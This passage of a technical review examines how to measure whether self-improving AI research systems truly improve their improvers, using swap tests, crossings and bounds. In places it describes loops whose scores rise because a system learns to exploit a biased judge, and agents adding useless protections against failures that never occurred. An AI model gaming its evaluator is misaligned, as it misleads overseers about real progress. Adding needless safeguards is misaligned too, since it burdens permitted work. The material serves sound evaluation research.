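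The virtual-cell campaign could mislead an analyst in the other direction. The correlation between the proxy and the official score rose from 0.24 for the first version to 0.88 for the version the system adopted on Day 17. But the typical new record after Day 21 added only 0.0013, a small fraction of the step on Day 9. An analyst who judged the improver by the size of its gains would conclude that it had got worse. It is more likely that the easy gains had run out, but nobody ran the late search tools on the early model, so the records can't show which explanation is right.

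The mediation formula requires overlap, which is missing here. The later improver has no chance of appearing in state A, so one of the average scores in the formula would have to be taken over a group with no members. Regression has the same problem. If every modified run has the new improver and every unmodified run has the old one, the data columns for the modification and the improver are identical, and no calculation can separate their effects. If a few runs break the pattern, the software will return an estimate, but it will depend heavily on those runs and on the assumed shape of the relationship.

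Real loops need not be this rigid. Chen and colleagues note that random updates or different histories can produce different improvers in the same state, though systems that edit their improver only through their own retained changes come close to the worst case. A language model that writes search code might well write different code on a second attempt from the same checkpoint, which would restore some overlap.

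An analyst can make the improver condition believable by including in X everything that influenced the outer loop. But the more X includes, the more nearly it determines the improver, and the fewer runs share the same X. In the extreme case, X is the complete checkpoint. Hidden causes are then not a concern, as with a fork, but ordinary records will hardly ever contain two runs with the same checkpoint. Collecting more records of the same kind does not solve this. An evaluator has to create the missing combinations, for instance with a swap test, which runs both improvers from identical starting artifacts.

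### Gains that come from the scoring

The discussion so far has assumed that the scores are accurate. Two further propositions by Chen and colleagues concern loops whose scores rise although the systems have not improved, or have improved less than the scores indicate.

A loop can accept changes and raise its development score even if every proposal is useless. For example, a loop might score the initial system and then 99 useless proposals, each with an independent random error, and accept a proposal whenever its score beats the current best. The first proposal has a 1/2 chance of beating the initial system. The second is accepted only if its error is the largest of three, which has probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the development score rises by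 2.51σ on average, but an audit with fresh, unbiased errors would show an average gain of zero.

Each of Qu and Lu's runs had 30 proposals, for which the same calculation gives about 3 accepted changes. A short list of accepted changes is therefore poor evidence of progress. Their original search code found the same two changes in all three repeats, which is more persuasive because it would rarely happen by chance.

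This error can also distort the split between artifact and improver, because the false gain grows with the number of candidates a loop scores. Suppose σ is 0.02, and a new improver scores 999 useless candidates in the time the old one scores 99. The expected false gain is 0.065 with the new improver and 0.050 with the old one. An analyst who used development scores would estimate an indirect effect of 0.015, even though neither improver had found a better candidate.

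The calculation is a benchmark, not a prediction. Candidates that face the same development tasks usually share some of their errors, which reduces the effect, and if the errors were identical the loop would accept nothing. But similar overstatement occurs in practice. Chen and colleagues review a project called Athanor, in which researchers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates and found that 19 had original scores above the average of their later ones. Wang and colleagues found that after about 100 variants had competed on the same held-out cells, a local gain of 0.003 did not carry over to the official score.

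An acceptance rule can also let useless changes through even when none of them gets a lucky score. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) studied agents that add protection against failures that never happened. When the loop accepted any change that did not lower the score, the useless protection appeared in 1, 8, 10 and 11 of 60 cases over four successive rounds. When the loop required a strict improvement, the number stayed at 2, because the protection was accepted only as part of a batch that also contained something useful.

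Fresh audit tasks remove the advantage of lucky scores, but they don't help if the audit's grader makes the same mistakes as the development judge. Let b be the amount by which the development judge overrates a system, and let λ be the fraction of that bias that the audit grader shares. Chen and colleagues show that, if the remaining audit errors average out, the audited gain exceeds the true gain by

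λ × (average b of the final system − b of the initial system)

A bias that favours every system equally cancels out, but a bias that the loop learns to exploit can inflate the measured gain. For example, if the development judge overrates the initial system by 0.02 and the final one by 0.12, and the audit grader shares half of that bias, the audit overstates the gain by 0.05. If only the new improver has learned to exploit the judge, that 0.05 becomes part of the indirect effect. Further audits with the same grader would repeat the error.

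Using a judge from another developer is not a reliable remedy. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained against its own judge. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that exactly matched a hidden key stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers. An evaluator can measure λ only against a reference with unrelated errors, such as an executable test or a panel of experts.

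*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much change an evaluation reports when the model has not changed. The study tracked which problems a language model learned or forgot during self-training, in which it learns from its own answers. As a control, Xu and colleagues ran the same evaluation more than once on an untrained copy of the model. With one answer per problem, the copy appeared to learn 6 of 200 mathematics problems and forget 9. Most of these apparent changes came from servers processing many requests together, which can alter an answer even when the settings call for no randomness. When Xu and colleagues estimated success rates from 128 answers per problem and allowed a margin for noise, the copy appeared to learn nothing and forget one problem.

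Their other example is a popular test for new abilities, which counts a problem as newly within reach if the original model never solved it in 128 attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. The untrained copy passed this test on 7 of the 25 problems that the original model had never solved. None of the seven passed when the test required two successes, but across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, Xu and colleagues found that this stricter test still had a false-positive rate of 5.8%. Estimates of this rate from only four evaluations of the untrained model ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine evaluations to bring the estimates reliably within two percentage points of the figure from all eleven.

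An evaluator of research systems can use the same kind of control by comparing an improver with itself. If both arms use the same search code and the "indirect effect" still comes out at 0.03, a measured effect of 0.04 means little. One such comparison is not enough, for the same reason that one frozen evaluation was not. To control for selection, the evaluator can run the loop with shuffled feedback, so that it keeps changes at random. Only 17 of the 90 studies Chen and colleagues examined included a control of this general type.

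Xu and colleagues also show that one run can establish little about a method. They trained the same model three times with the same majority-vote procedure, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. The first run alone would have looked like a modest success.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Even with many comparable runs and a sound audit, an analyst can't tell from the records whether there are hidden common causes. Imai and colleagues prove that in a standard linear model, if the improver condition may fail, even data from a randomized trial are compatible with an indirect effect of any size and either sign. *Sensitivity analysis* therefore calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to erase the estimated effect.

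In the tabu-list example, modified runs scored 0.10 higher with a list than without one. Suppose a hidden cause adds the same amount to a run's score regardless of the run's search code. The gap it creates equals that amount multiplied by the difference in the cause's frequency between the two groups. Easy data added 0.20 and was 50 percentage points more common among runs with a list, so it accounted for the whole gap. A cause that was only 25 points more common would need to add 0.40 to produce the same gap.

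Analysts can compare such figures with the causes they recorded. If the strongest recorded cause adds 0.05 and is 20 percentage points more common in one group, it explains a gap of 0.01. A hidden cause would have to explain a gap ten times as large to remove the effect. That may seem unlikely, but this is a judgment about things nobody measured.

Imai and colleagues developed a more general version for mediators that vary by degree, such as the number of candidates an improver tests per round. It uses one regression that predicts the mediator from the modification and another that predicts the score from both. Each regression leaves some variation unexplained, and ρ is the correlation between the two error terms. Under the improver condition ρ is zero, while a hidden common cause makes it positive or negative. The data can't reveal ρ, so the analyst tries a range of values:

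indirect effect = (βσ₁/σ₂) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Here β is the effect of the modification on the mediator, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads left in the score and the mediator after allowing for the modification, and r is the correlation between those two remainders. All four come from the data. The indirect effect is zero exactly when ρ = r, so r is the break-even value. The square of ρ equals the share of unexplained variation in the mediator that the hidden cause accounts for, multiplied by the corresponding share for the score. If the break-even value is 0.3, a hidden cause could reduce the indirect effect to zero by accounting for 30% of the unexplained variation in both the mediator and the score.

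In their worked example, 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one presenting it as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report made students more concerned about public order, and this concern appeared to lower their tolerance of the Klan by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. The estimate would keep its sign unless ρ were below −0.68. The most obvious hidden cause was political ideology, but Imai and colleagues expected conservative students to be both more concerned about order and more tolerant of the Klan. That would make ρ positive, so correcting for it would strengthen the finding.

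The likely direction of the bias can be just as informative in a research system. If an outer loop rewrites its search code mainly in runs that are going well, ρ is probably positive and the estimated benefit of the rewrite is too high. If people repair only runs with poor prospects, ρ is probably negative and the estimate is too low. An analyst who knows which mechanism dominates can treat the estimate as an upper or lower limit, respectively, without knowing ρ exactly.

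The method covers only hidden causes that precede the modification, so it doesn't account for changes the modification makes to the log. It also doesn't correct for a biased grader. If the audit overrates whatever the new improver produces, the improver really does raise the measured score, and the estimate can be wrong even when ρ is zero.

Sensitivity analysis also cannot repair missing overlap. It estimates how much of the observed difference between runs with the same modification status but different improvers might be spurious. If every modified run has one improver and every unmodified run has another, there is no such difference. The mediator then has no variation left after allowing for the modification, so σ₂ is zero and the formula divides by zero. In the example with states A and B, no assumption about hidden causes can replace the missing score of the later improver from state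 A, which can be obtained only by running that improver from that state.

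## Experiments that exchange the improver

An experimenter can run a later improver from an earlier starting point with little more than a second copy of the system and the compute to run it, but few have tried. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, none later than mid-October 2026, whose researchers describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 26 of them, the researchers claim that the improver itself got better. Only 4 of those 26 ran an earlier and a later improver from identical starting artifacts on a matched budget. Another 3 used identical starts but didn't state that the budgets were equal. Seven compared a full run with one in which the improver stayed fixed, 9 made some other comparison, such as freezing an evaluator, and 3 made none.

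The proposed system did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons, but this is less impressive than it looks because most of the comparisons don't isolate the improver.

### Which scores each design supplies

Splitting the total effect fully requires all four values of Y(o, p). A swap test runs both improvers from the same artifact, so it supplies only two of them. With the old artifact, these are Y(old, old) and Y(old, new), and their difference is what the new improver adds to the old system. With the new artifact, the difference is the natural indirect effect. Neither version of the test measures the artifact's contribution or the interaction.

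A *frozen-improver comparison* starts two runs from the same artifact and the same improver, then lets the improver change in only one of them. The frozen run gives Y(old, old). The other run doesn't give any of the other three values, because its improver keeps changing until the budget runs out. The difference between the two runs' outcomes is the value of letting the improver change, including the effects of working on better artifacts along the way.

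A transfer experiment runs a system on tasks other than the ones it developed on. If the artifact and the improver are transferred together, the experiment measures their joint effect on the new tasks. A full crossing runs every improver with every artifact.

| Design | Scores it supplies | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Swap test | Two scores with the same artifact | Effect of the new improver on that artifact |
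| Frozen-improver comparison | Y(old, old), and a run whose improver keeps changing | Value of letting the improver change |
| Transfer of the whole system | Y(old, old) and Y(new, new) on new tasks | Total effect on those tasks |
| Full crossing | All four | The split in both orders, and the interaction |

### Swap tests that found a better improver

The oldest swap test in the survey is from 2024. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues built STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, a program that improves other programs, and applied it to its own code. They then ran the improver from each iteration on the same held-out tasks, starting from the same initial solutions. The self-improved version did better when the underlying language model was GPT-4, but not when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The advantage therefore depended on both the new code and the model running it. Chen and colleagues also reviewed 20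 established works on self-improvement, and only STOP had a swap test on a matched budget.

A larger system, MetaRSI, can generate training data, edit the prompts and tools around a model, or train the model itself. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, describe one agent that decides the order of these operations and rewrites how each proposes changes, and another that revises the scheduling policy. Chen and colleagues report that the swap test used two copies of one released system. On the same budget and with sealed data, the original improver added 4.9 points to one copy and the updated improver added 7.2 to the other.

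The updated improver thus gained 2.3 points more from that starting system. The test doesn't show how much of MetaRSI's overall progress came from better improvers. Measuring that would require at least one more starting system. In Tan and colleagues' setup, the model being improved also plays every role in the loop, including proposing the changes. Training it can therefore alter the proposer during the test, so the 2.3 points may include differences that arose after the test began.

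In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load when it needs them. They wrote a "meta-skill" that tells an agent how to optimize other skills, and had the agent use it to optimize the meta-skill itself. On 83 tasks, skills the agent developed with the refined meta-skill passed 60.7% of trials, compared with 55.9% for skills developed with the original. In the notation above, these pass rates are Y(old, new) and Y(old, old), respectively.

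Both conditions appear to have the same starting point. Every task skill began as a template that named the task but gave no guidance, and Tao and colleagues describe the comparison as replacing one meta-skill with the other. Both conditions also allowed up to four candidate versions of each skill, but the agent decides when to stop, so one meta-skill may have led it to produce more candidates. Refining the meta-skill also used about as many tokens as optimizing eleven task skills, and the original meta-skill received no equivalent. Spread over 83 skills, those tokens would produce about half an extra candidate per skill. Extra candidates do help, since the pass rate on a selected subset of tasks rose from 47.5% with one candidate to 82.5% with eight, but half a candidate probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the conditions.

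The average combines very different results across fields. The refined meta-skill gained 24 points in mathematics, 22 in media production and 11 in software engineering, but lost between 3 and 5 points in cybersecurity, natural science and industrial systems. The nine media tasks account for half of the net gain. These results give a laboratory that works mainly on industrial systems no reason to install the refined version.

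*Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise estimate. It presents SpecRSI, a system designed to search for better agents on a limited testing budget. SpecRSI's improver has three learned components, which draft edits, predict which lines of work will succeed, and choose what to do next. The researchers trained these components on the results of completed searches, then ran the untrained and trained versions from the same starting agent. The gain was 5.7 percentage points with the untrained version and 6.9 with the trained one. The difference was positive for all five random seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.29 points. Chen and colleagues count this among the tests not reported to have used equal budgets.

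Xu and colleagues also tested combinations of two changes to the improver: training its components and replacing a simple greedy search with a more elaborate tree search. Training added 0.80 points with greedy search and 1.30 points with tree search. The version with both changes beat the version with neither by 2.00 points, so tree search alone must have added 0.70. The remaining 0.50 comes from the interaction between the two changes. Transplanting only the search code, without the trained components, would therefore lose most of the benefit.

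### What an improver carries with it

A new improver can win a swap test because it comes with finished solutions. One system in the survey, SwarmRSI, began new tasks with a store of research notes from earlier work. Both survey coders initially classified this as a comparison from identical starting points. Chen and colleagues later reclassified it because the notes contained components of solutions.

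Yang and Xu (2026) found the same problem while building the system in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*. A language model with fixed weights controls a simulated robot arm, guided by a text of rules and measured facts. A second text, the method, explains how to revise the first after failures, and the system can rewrite the method too. When the system first tried to do so, it filled the method with operating instructions for that particular arm. Such a method could easily have raised scores on the arm without making the system any better at learning. Yang and Xu therefore added a check that rejects any method naming something specific to the robot, and the system adopted a rewrite only after that.

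Yang and Xu compared the original method with the rewritten one in three fresh runs each, using the same starting text, tasks, seeds and limit on model requests. The audit used sequences of skills that the improvement procedure had never been given. They report that the new method scored higher, but that three runs each were too few to resolve the difference. The robot also hit the table in two audit episodes under texts from the new method and in none under texts from the original, so the new method failed a safety criterion that the researchers had fixed in advance. The new method would look somewhat better if Y measured only completed tasks, but it might look worse if Y included the safety criterion.

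### A tie with a human-built improver

The most ambitious swap test so far ended in a tie. It used AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which does machine-learning and algorithm-design tasks. The system keeps a rewrite if the inner agent's solutions then score better on hidden data. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran it for eight days. It proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Throughout the run, the outer agent was a commercial product that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

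In the *ignition test*, Srikanth and colleagues gave the outer role to an agent that the loop had produced. Each arm started from the inner agent that the loop had accepted at step 47 and had three runs of 50 steps. That agent also did the rewriting in one arm, while the engineers' product did it in the other. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

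Both scores use the new artifact, so the test could in principle estimate a natural indirect effect, but the comparison improver isn't an earlier version of the same system. No arm used the step-0 agent as the outer agent. If that agent had finished at 0.75, the tie would mean the loop had turned a weak improver into one as good as the product of two years of engineering. If it had also finished at 0.78, the tie would mean the choice of outer agent hardly matters in this loop. Three runs with the step-0 agent would have been more informative than three more runs of either existing arm.

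The scores are also development scores, because the outer loop uses the hidden data to decide which rewrites to keep. This inflates them, possibly by different amounts in the two arms.

Scores may also have a ceiling. The original run continued from the same step-47 agent, with the engineers' product as the improver, and finished at 0.778. Three sets of runs ended within 0.004 of each other, which suggests that gains beyond 0.78 are hard to find. If so, a test at 50 steps would hide a difference in speed. The arm with the loop's own agent reached its final range after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other arm. This is a reason to run a shorter test next time, but it isn't evidence of a better improver, because each arm had only three runs and nobody chose the comparison point beforehand.

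### Freezing the improver

*Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, contains the best-known frozen-improver comparison. It compared normal runs, in which the meta agent can rewrite itself, with control runs in which the initial meta agent did all the editing. There were five runs of each type, lasting 100 iterations each, and each run covered both paper review and designing reward functions for a robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks.

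| | Initial agent | Meta agent frozen | Meta agent free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Robot reward design | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 |

The zeros in the paper-review result come from a formatting problem. The task is to predict whether a conference accepted a paper, and the initial agent has no code to put its answer in the required format. Every answer therefore counts as wrong, even if the language model predicted correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an interface failure and acknowledge that part of the early improvement consists of learning the format. An agent that printed "accept" or "reject" at random would score about 0.5, so fixing the format could account for most of the gain from 0.0 to 0.710. The frozen meta agent usually failed to find that fix in 100 iterations, which is a weakness in an improver, but this is little evidence of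 how well either system would refine a reviewer that already worked.

The robot task gives a more useful comparison. With the meta agent frozen, scores rose from 0.060 to 0.213, about half of the gain in the normal runs, so the system could improve substantially without any change to the improver. The bootstrap intervals for the median were 0.180 to 0.348 with the meta agent frozen and 0.355 to 0.436 in the normal runs. With only five runs, such an interval normally stretches from the lowest run to the highest, so the worst normal run apparently beat the best frozen one.

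But the format failure could affect the robot scores too. To save compute, the researchers first tested each new agent on a few tasks, and an agent that failed this test in either domain received zero for the remaining training tasks in both. An agent that wrote good reward functions but badly formatted reviews would score poorly, and the loop would be less likely to build on it. Some of the 0.159 difference on the robot task may therefore come from the output format in paper review.

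SpecRSI includes a longer comparison with a frozen improver. After 20 rounds, the version that kept training its improver had accumulated gains of 42.1 points, compared with 21.2 for the version with a frozen improver. Each version continued from its own previous output, so after the first round they were working on different agents, and the 20.9-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the improver alone. The gap averages about one point a round, close to the 1.2 points in the swap test. If the two experiments are comparable, this gives no sign that the advantage grows with each round of training, although diminishing returns could be hiding such growth. Chen and colleagues argue that claiming compounding requires repeated swap tests over the course of training.

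### An experiment that fills all four cells

*Hyperagents* also contains the experiment closest to the full table. Zhang and colleagues took one program from each of five earlier runs on paper review and robot design and moved it to a new domain, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They chose programs whose descendants had improved most, giving less weight to improvements that took many generations. They then measured improvement@k by giving each frozen meta agent 50 iterations. The median gain was 0.630 with the transferred programs and 0.0 with the initial one.

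Chen and colleagues did not count this as a swap test, because the task agent was transferred along with the meta agent. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* addresses this objection with runs that transferred only one of the two agents. Every starting program had a median score of zero on the new tasks, so each gain equals the final score. Intervals are in brackets.

| | Initial meta agent | Transferred meta agent |
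|---|---|---|
| Initial task agent | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660) |
| Transferred task agent | 0.100 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630) |

Zhang and colleagues don't calculate natural direct and indirect effects, but these can be calculated from the medians in the table, taken at face value. Installing the artifact first adds 0.10, and then installing the improver adds 0.53, or 84% of the total gain. In the reverse order, the improver adds 0.62, or 98%, and the artifact adds 0.01. The interaction is −0.09.

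Medians are a poor basis for this calculation because the effects are defined by averages. If the intervals span the lowest and highest of the five runs, at least one run with only the transferred task agent reached 0.56, and the average for that cell must lie between 0.15 and 0.26. Applying the same reasoning to the other cells lowers the improver's share to between 58% and 82% when the artifact comes first, while the share remains close to 100% when the improver comes first. The meta agent therefore still accounts for most of the benefit in either order, but for nearly all of it only when the improver comes first.

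The choice of domain also favours the improver. Neither task agent could grade mathematics at the start, so the artifact could contribute no immediate gain. The scores of zero again reflect answers in the wrong format, at least for the initial agent. The experiment gives good evidence that the transferred meta agent is better at turning a non-working program into a working one in an unfamiliar domain. It doesn't show how much of the 0.710 in paper review is due to the artifact and how much to the improver, which would require running both hybrids in that domain.

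Two further experiments bear on how long the advantage lasts. With 200 iterations and a meta agent that was free to change, the transferred programs reached 0.640 and the initial program 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The initial program had achieved almost nothing in 50 iterations with its meta agent frozen, so the transferred improver's large advantage at that point was mostly temporary.

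The researchers also paired a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a human-built grader for this benchmark that already produced valid answers. Over 200 iterations, the grader's test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and its score on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The system can therefore improve an artifact that is already good, but the researchers did not run the initial meta agent from ProofAutoGrader, so the contribution of the better improver is unknown. That run would be especially valuable because it would compare the improvers from a start where formatting isn't the obstacle.

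### Crossing models instead of improvers

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest crossed experiment. It studied agents that improve by editing their *harness*, the prompts, skills, memories and tools around a language model. The experiment varied both the model that updates the harness and the model that solves the tasks. It paired seven updaters with three solvers on three benchmarks, which gives 21 combinations per benchmark. Within a benchmark, every pair had the same starting harness, tasks and budget.

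The choice of updater made little difference. Averaged over the three solvers, the gains from the best and worst updaters differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any benchmark. No updater was consistently best. Qwen3-235B came first on software engineering and last on tool use, and the smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, came first on a benchmark of skills. In one task, that small model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 wrote skills with essentially the same steps, and both skills raised the solver's score from 0.67 to 1.0.

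Even 3.1 points may exaggerate the differences, because chance alone will separate the best from the worst of seven equally good updaters. If each average had a standard error of one point and the errors were independent and normal, the expected gap would be 2.7 points. On the other hand, Lin and colleagues' scoring method draws the averages together. They score each task with the harness that existed before the updater saw that task, which prevents the updater from learning the answer but also means that every pair attempts the first batch with the same starting harness.

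The solver mattered much more, and only partly because strong models start with higher scores. On software engineering, the best gain from updates was 19.3 points for Qwen3-235B, 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.4 for Qwen3-32B. Opus had little room to improve, while the smaller Qwen model often failed to load the new skills or follow them. An improver's measured value therefore depends heavily on the solver used to test it, which is an interaction between artifact and improver.

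All seven updaters used the same prompts and update procedure, and only the language model behind them changed. Each model came from a company's training process, not from an earlier round of the loop. The experiment helps a developer decide which model to pay for as an updater. Because it didn't test a self-modified improver, it can't show whether a system that rewrites its own update procedure ends up with a better one.

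*Hyperagents* instead keeps the language model fixed while the procedure around it changes. Its large effect is consistent with the small one in the crossed experiment, because the choice of model may matter little under a given procedure even though adopting a procedure that keeps and consults records may matter a lot. The two experiments also had very different starting points, since the harnesses in the crossed experiment already worked.

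### How many runs a swap test needs

A swap test has to distinguish the improver's effect from the ordinary variation between runs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the final score among runs with the same components, and δ the smallest effect worth detecting. With *n* independent runs in each arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Solving for *n* gives

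n ≈ 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ² runs in each arm

The interaction combines four averages instead of two, so its variance is 4σ²/n. Detecting an interaction of the same size therefore takes about 32σ²/δ² runs in each of the four cells.

| Size of effect | Swap test, total runs | Interaction of the same size, total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 8 | 32 |
| σ | 32 | 128 |
| σ/2 | 128 | 512 |

The smallest designs need a few more runs than this, because the experimenter also has to estimate σ. With three runs in each arm, as in the ignition test, an effect would have to be about 3σ for a good chance of detection. AIDE² took eight days for 100 versions of its agent, so a 50-step run takes about four days at that pace. Detecting an effect of one σ would take 32 runs instead of 6, or about 128 days of running time in total, though separate machines could share the work. If σ were 0.01, detecting a true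 difference of 0.002, the size of the gap between the two arms, would take 400 runs in each arm. Srikanth and colleagues judged even a modest increase in the number of runs prohibitively expensive, because they would also want to test each final agent on outside benchmarks.

Testing the final agents on more tasks takes fewer resources than adding runs, but it reduces only measurement noise. If one search happened to find a good idea and another did not, more testing will not remove that difference.

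Pairing can save runs. If the experimenter starts both improvers from the same checkpoint and their final scores correlate at ρ, the test needs about 16(1 − ρ)σ²/δ² pairs, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs. The interval for SpecRSI implies that the paired difference varied by only about 0.07 points between seeds, against an effect of 1.2, so five pairs were ample. Short searches from many starting points, such as the 83 tasks in Skill∞, also help if the experimenter wants to know the average effect over those starts.

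A full crossing needs fewer runs than the table indicates if the main goal is to estimate the improver's average effect over both artifacts. All four cells contribute to that average, so 8σ²/δ² runs per cell are enough, which is the same total as for a swap test. The average is also the improver's Shapley value. An experimenter with 32 runs could put eight in each cell, estimate the average effect as precisely as a swap test estimates the effect on one artifact, and also get a rough estimate of the interaction. The estimate for either artifact alone would have twice the variance it has in a swap test with the same number of runs.

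All of these counts refer to one old improver and one new one. A laboratory that produces a single new improver and runs it 16 times can show that this improver is better, but the modification process may have produced it by luck. To claim that the process reliably produces better improvers, the laboratory has to repeat the process and test several of the results, as Zhang and colleagues did with programs from five separate runs. Of the 90 studies in the survey, only 20 audited even two complete runs of their loop.

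## Bounds when components cannot be exchanged cleanly

A swap test works only if an improver still functions beside another version's artifact. When it doesn't, at least one of the four scores can't be measured, even with more runs. The remaining scores can still put *bounds* on each effect, which are the lowest and highest values that fit the evidence and any assumptions the analyst adds. No published study appears to have calculated such bounds for a self-modifying research system, so the examples below apply standard reasoning from medical statistics to invented numbers.

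### Four obstacles to an exchange

Shared weights are the hardest obstacle because they rule out a full hybrid when a single call to the model both solves the tasks and proposes the changes. An engineer can still build a partial hybrid by combining the new weights with the old prompts, search code and acceptance rule.

Incompatible interfaces cause more ordinary failures. If a new script reads its settings from a configuration file but the old search code looks for them in the script itself, the search may stop with an error, or it may keep editing lines that no longer have any effect. The second failure is worse because the run still finishes and produces a believable score. An evaluator can catch it by counting how many proposals changed the trained model.

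An improver tuned to its own artifact will usually still run with a different one, but perform poorly. Suppose the old search code avoids high learning rates because they made the old script unstable, although the new script would tolerate them. The low score from pairing the old search code with the new script accurately measures how the two perform together. No score is missing, and the poor fit enters the decomposition as an interaction.

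Memory can cause the opposite problem, inflating the hybrid's score because the new improver's notes contain pieces of the new script. An evaluator can run the hybrid twice, once with all the notes and once after deleting every note that contains part of a solution. If these runs score 0.52 and 0.44, and the old system scores 0.40, the improver's effect on the old script is probably between 0.04 and 0.12. The higher figure includes gains from solutions already in the notes, while the lower one may leave out gains from search advice that the evaluator deleted with them.

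### When a crash is part of the effect

In the earlier four-score example, the old script went from 0.30 to 0.40 in ten rounds, and the new one started at 0.36. Suppose an engineer runs the old search code with the new script, and the search code crashes in the first round. The new script still works, so the hybrid keeps its starting score of 0.36, and the direct effect of the new artifact is 0.36 − 0.40 = −0.04. If the engineer then writes a short adapter that lets the old search code read the new configuration file, the hybrid reaches 0.50 and the direct effect becomes 0.10.

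Both figures are correct, but they describe different installations. A laboratory that installed the new script alone would lose 0.04, and one that installed it with the adapter would gain 0.10. The second figure is usually more useful, since few laboratories would leave their search broken if they could repair it in an afternoon. But the adapter must only translate between formats, because one that also filters proposals or chooses which settings to expose adds part of a new improver to the hybrid.

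Some runs crash only because of the transplant, for example when a library is missing. The true score for such a run is unknown, and recording a low one makes the new artifact look worse than it is. A sham transplant catches some of these faults, but if the old improver crashes only when paired with the new script, the engineer has to read the error message to find the cause.

Medical researchers face a similar ambiguity. Breum and colleagues analyse a trial in which infants either ate or avoided peanuts, and ask how much of the protection against allergy came through a change in the immune system. They note that the direct effect is arguably not well defined, because an infant's immune response could be set to a given level in several ways. An engineer with two possible adapters has the same difficulty, but can test both.

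### Bounds with one score missing

Now suppose nobody can build the hybrid at all. The old system scores 0.40 and the modified one 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the missing score *h*, so that *h* = Y(new artifact, old improver). Then

direct effect = *h* − 0.40

indirect effect = 0.60 − *h*

Since *h* lies between 0 and 1, the direct effect lies between −0.40 and 0.60. The indirect effect has the same range, but it falls by as much as the direct effect rises, so the two always add up to 0.20.

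This step needs a score with limits at both ends. Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*, point out that without assumptions, an outcome with no limits gives bounds from minus infinity to infinity. Qu and Lu's score is in bits per byte, where higher is worse and there is no upper limit, so a hybrid could in principle be arbitrarily bad. An analyst would have to declare a worst credible score, perhaps that of an untrained model.

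The obvious assumption to add is that neither new part makes performance worse. This means the new artifact does at least as well as the old one with the old improver, so *h* ≥ 0.40, and the new improver does at least as well as the old one with the new artifact, so *h* ≤ 0.60. The direct effect must then lie between 0 and 0.20.

That removes four-fifths of the range, but the artifact could still account for all of the gain, none of it, or any share in between. The two measured scores neither support nor contradict a claim that half of the gain came from the improver. Richardson and colleagues quote a defence of reporting such wide bounds by Robins and Greenland, who argue that they show how much a decision depends on combining the data with strong prior beliefs.

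An audit that takes little compute can replace part of the assumption. If the new script scores 0.36 without any search, and the old improver never replaces a script with a worse one, then *h* is at least 0.36 and the direct effect is at least −0.04. These lower bounds are approximate because the improver selects changes by development score and may keep one that lowers the audited score.

### Can a new part do harm?

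A better artifact often leaves less room for improvement. That alone doesn't violate the assumption, because the new script can gain less than the old one and still finish ahead. The assumption fails when the new script starts higher but is so much harder to improve that it finishes behind. For example, it may be tuned so tightly that every change the old search code can make lowers its score. It then stays at 0.36 while the old script climbs from 0.30 to 0.40. The direct effect is −0.04 and the indirect effect is 0.24, which exceeds the total gain of 0.20.

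A new improver that suits only new code violates a different assumption, that the new improver cannot hurt the old system. The bounds above compare the improvers only on the new artifact, where this improver works well. If the analyst installs the improver first instead, it has to work on the old script. Suppose it cannot edit anything there, so the old script stays at 0.30. The improver's effect is then −0.10 and the artifact's is 0.30. An analyst who had made the assumption would have wrongly confined both effects to between 0 and 0.20.

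The new improver can also perform worse than the old one on the new artifact, as happened in Qu and Lu's search when their intermediate loop froze the batch size. If a modification combined a good script with such a change, *h* might be 0.65, giving a direct effect of 0.25 and an indirect effect of −0.05. A rising total score therefore does not rule out a harmful change to the improver, because the gain from a good enough artifact will outweigh the harm.

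If the other hybrid works, an analyst can use it to narrow the range. Suppose the new improver runs on the old script and scores 0.44. The interaction is then

0.60 − *h* − 0.44 + 0.40 = 0.56 − *h*

If the new improver would have found much of what the new script contains, the interaction is probably negative, so *h* is above 0.56. Assuming neither part hurts, the direct effect then lies between 0.16 and 0.20. If the new improver instead uses options that only the new script has, the interaction is probably positive, and the direct effect lies between 0 and 0.16.

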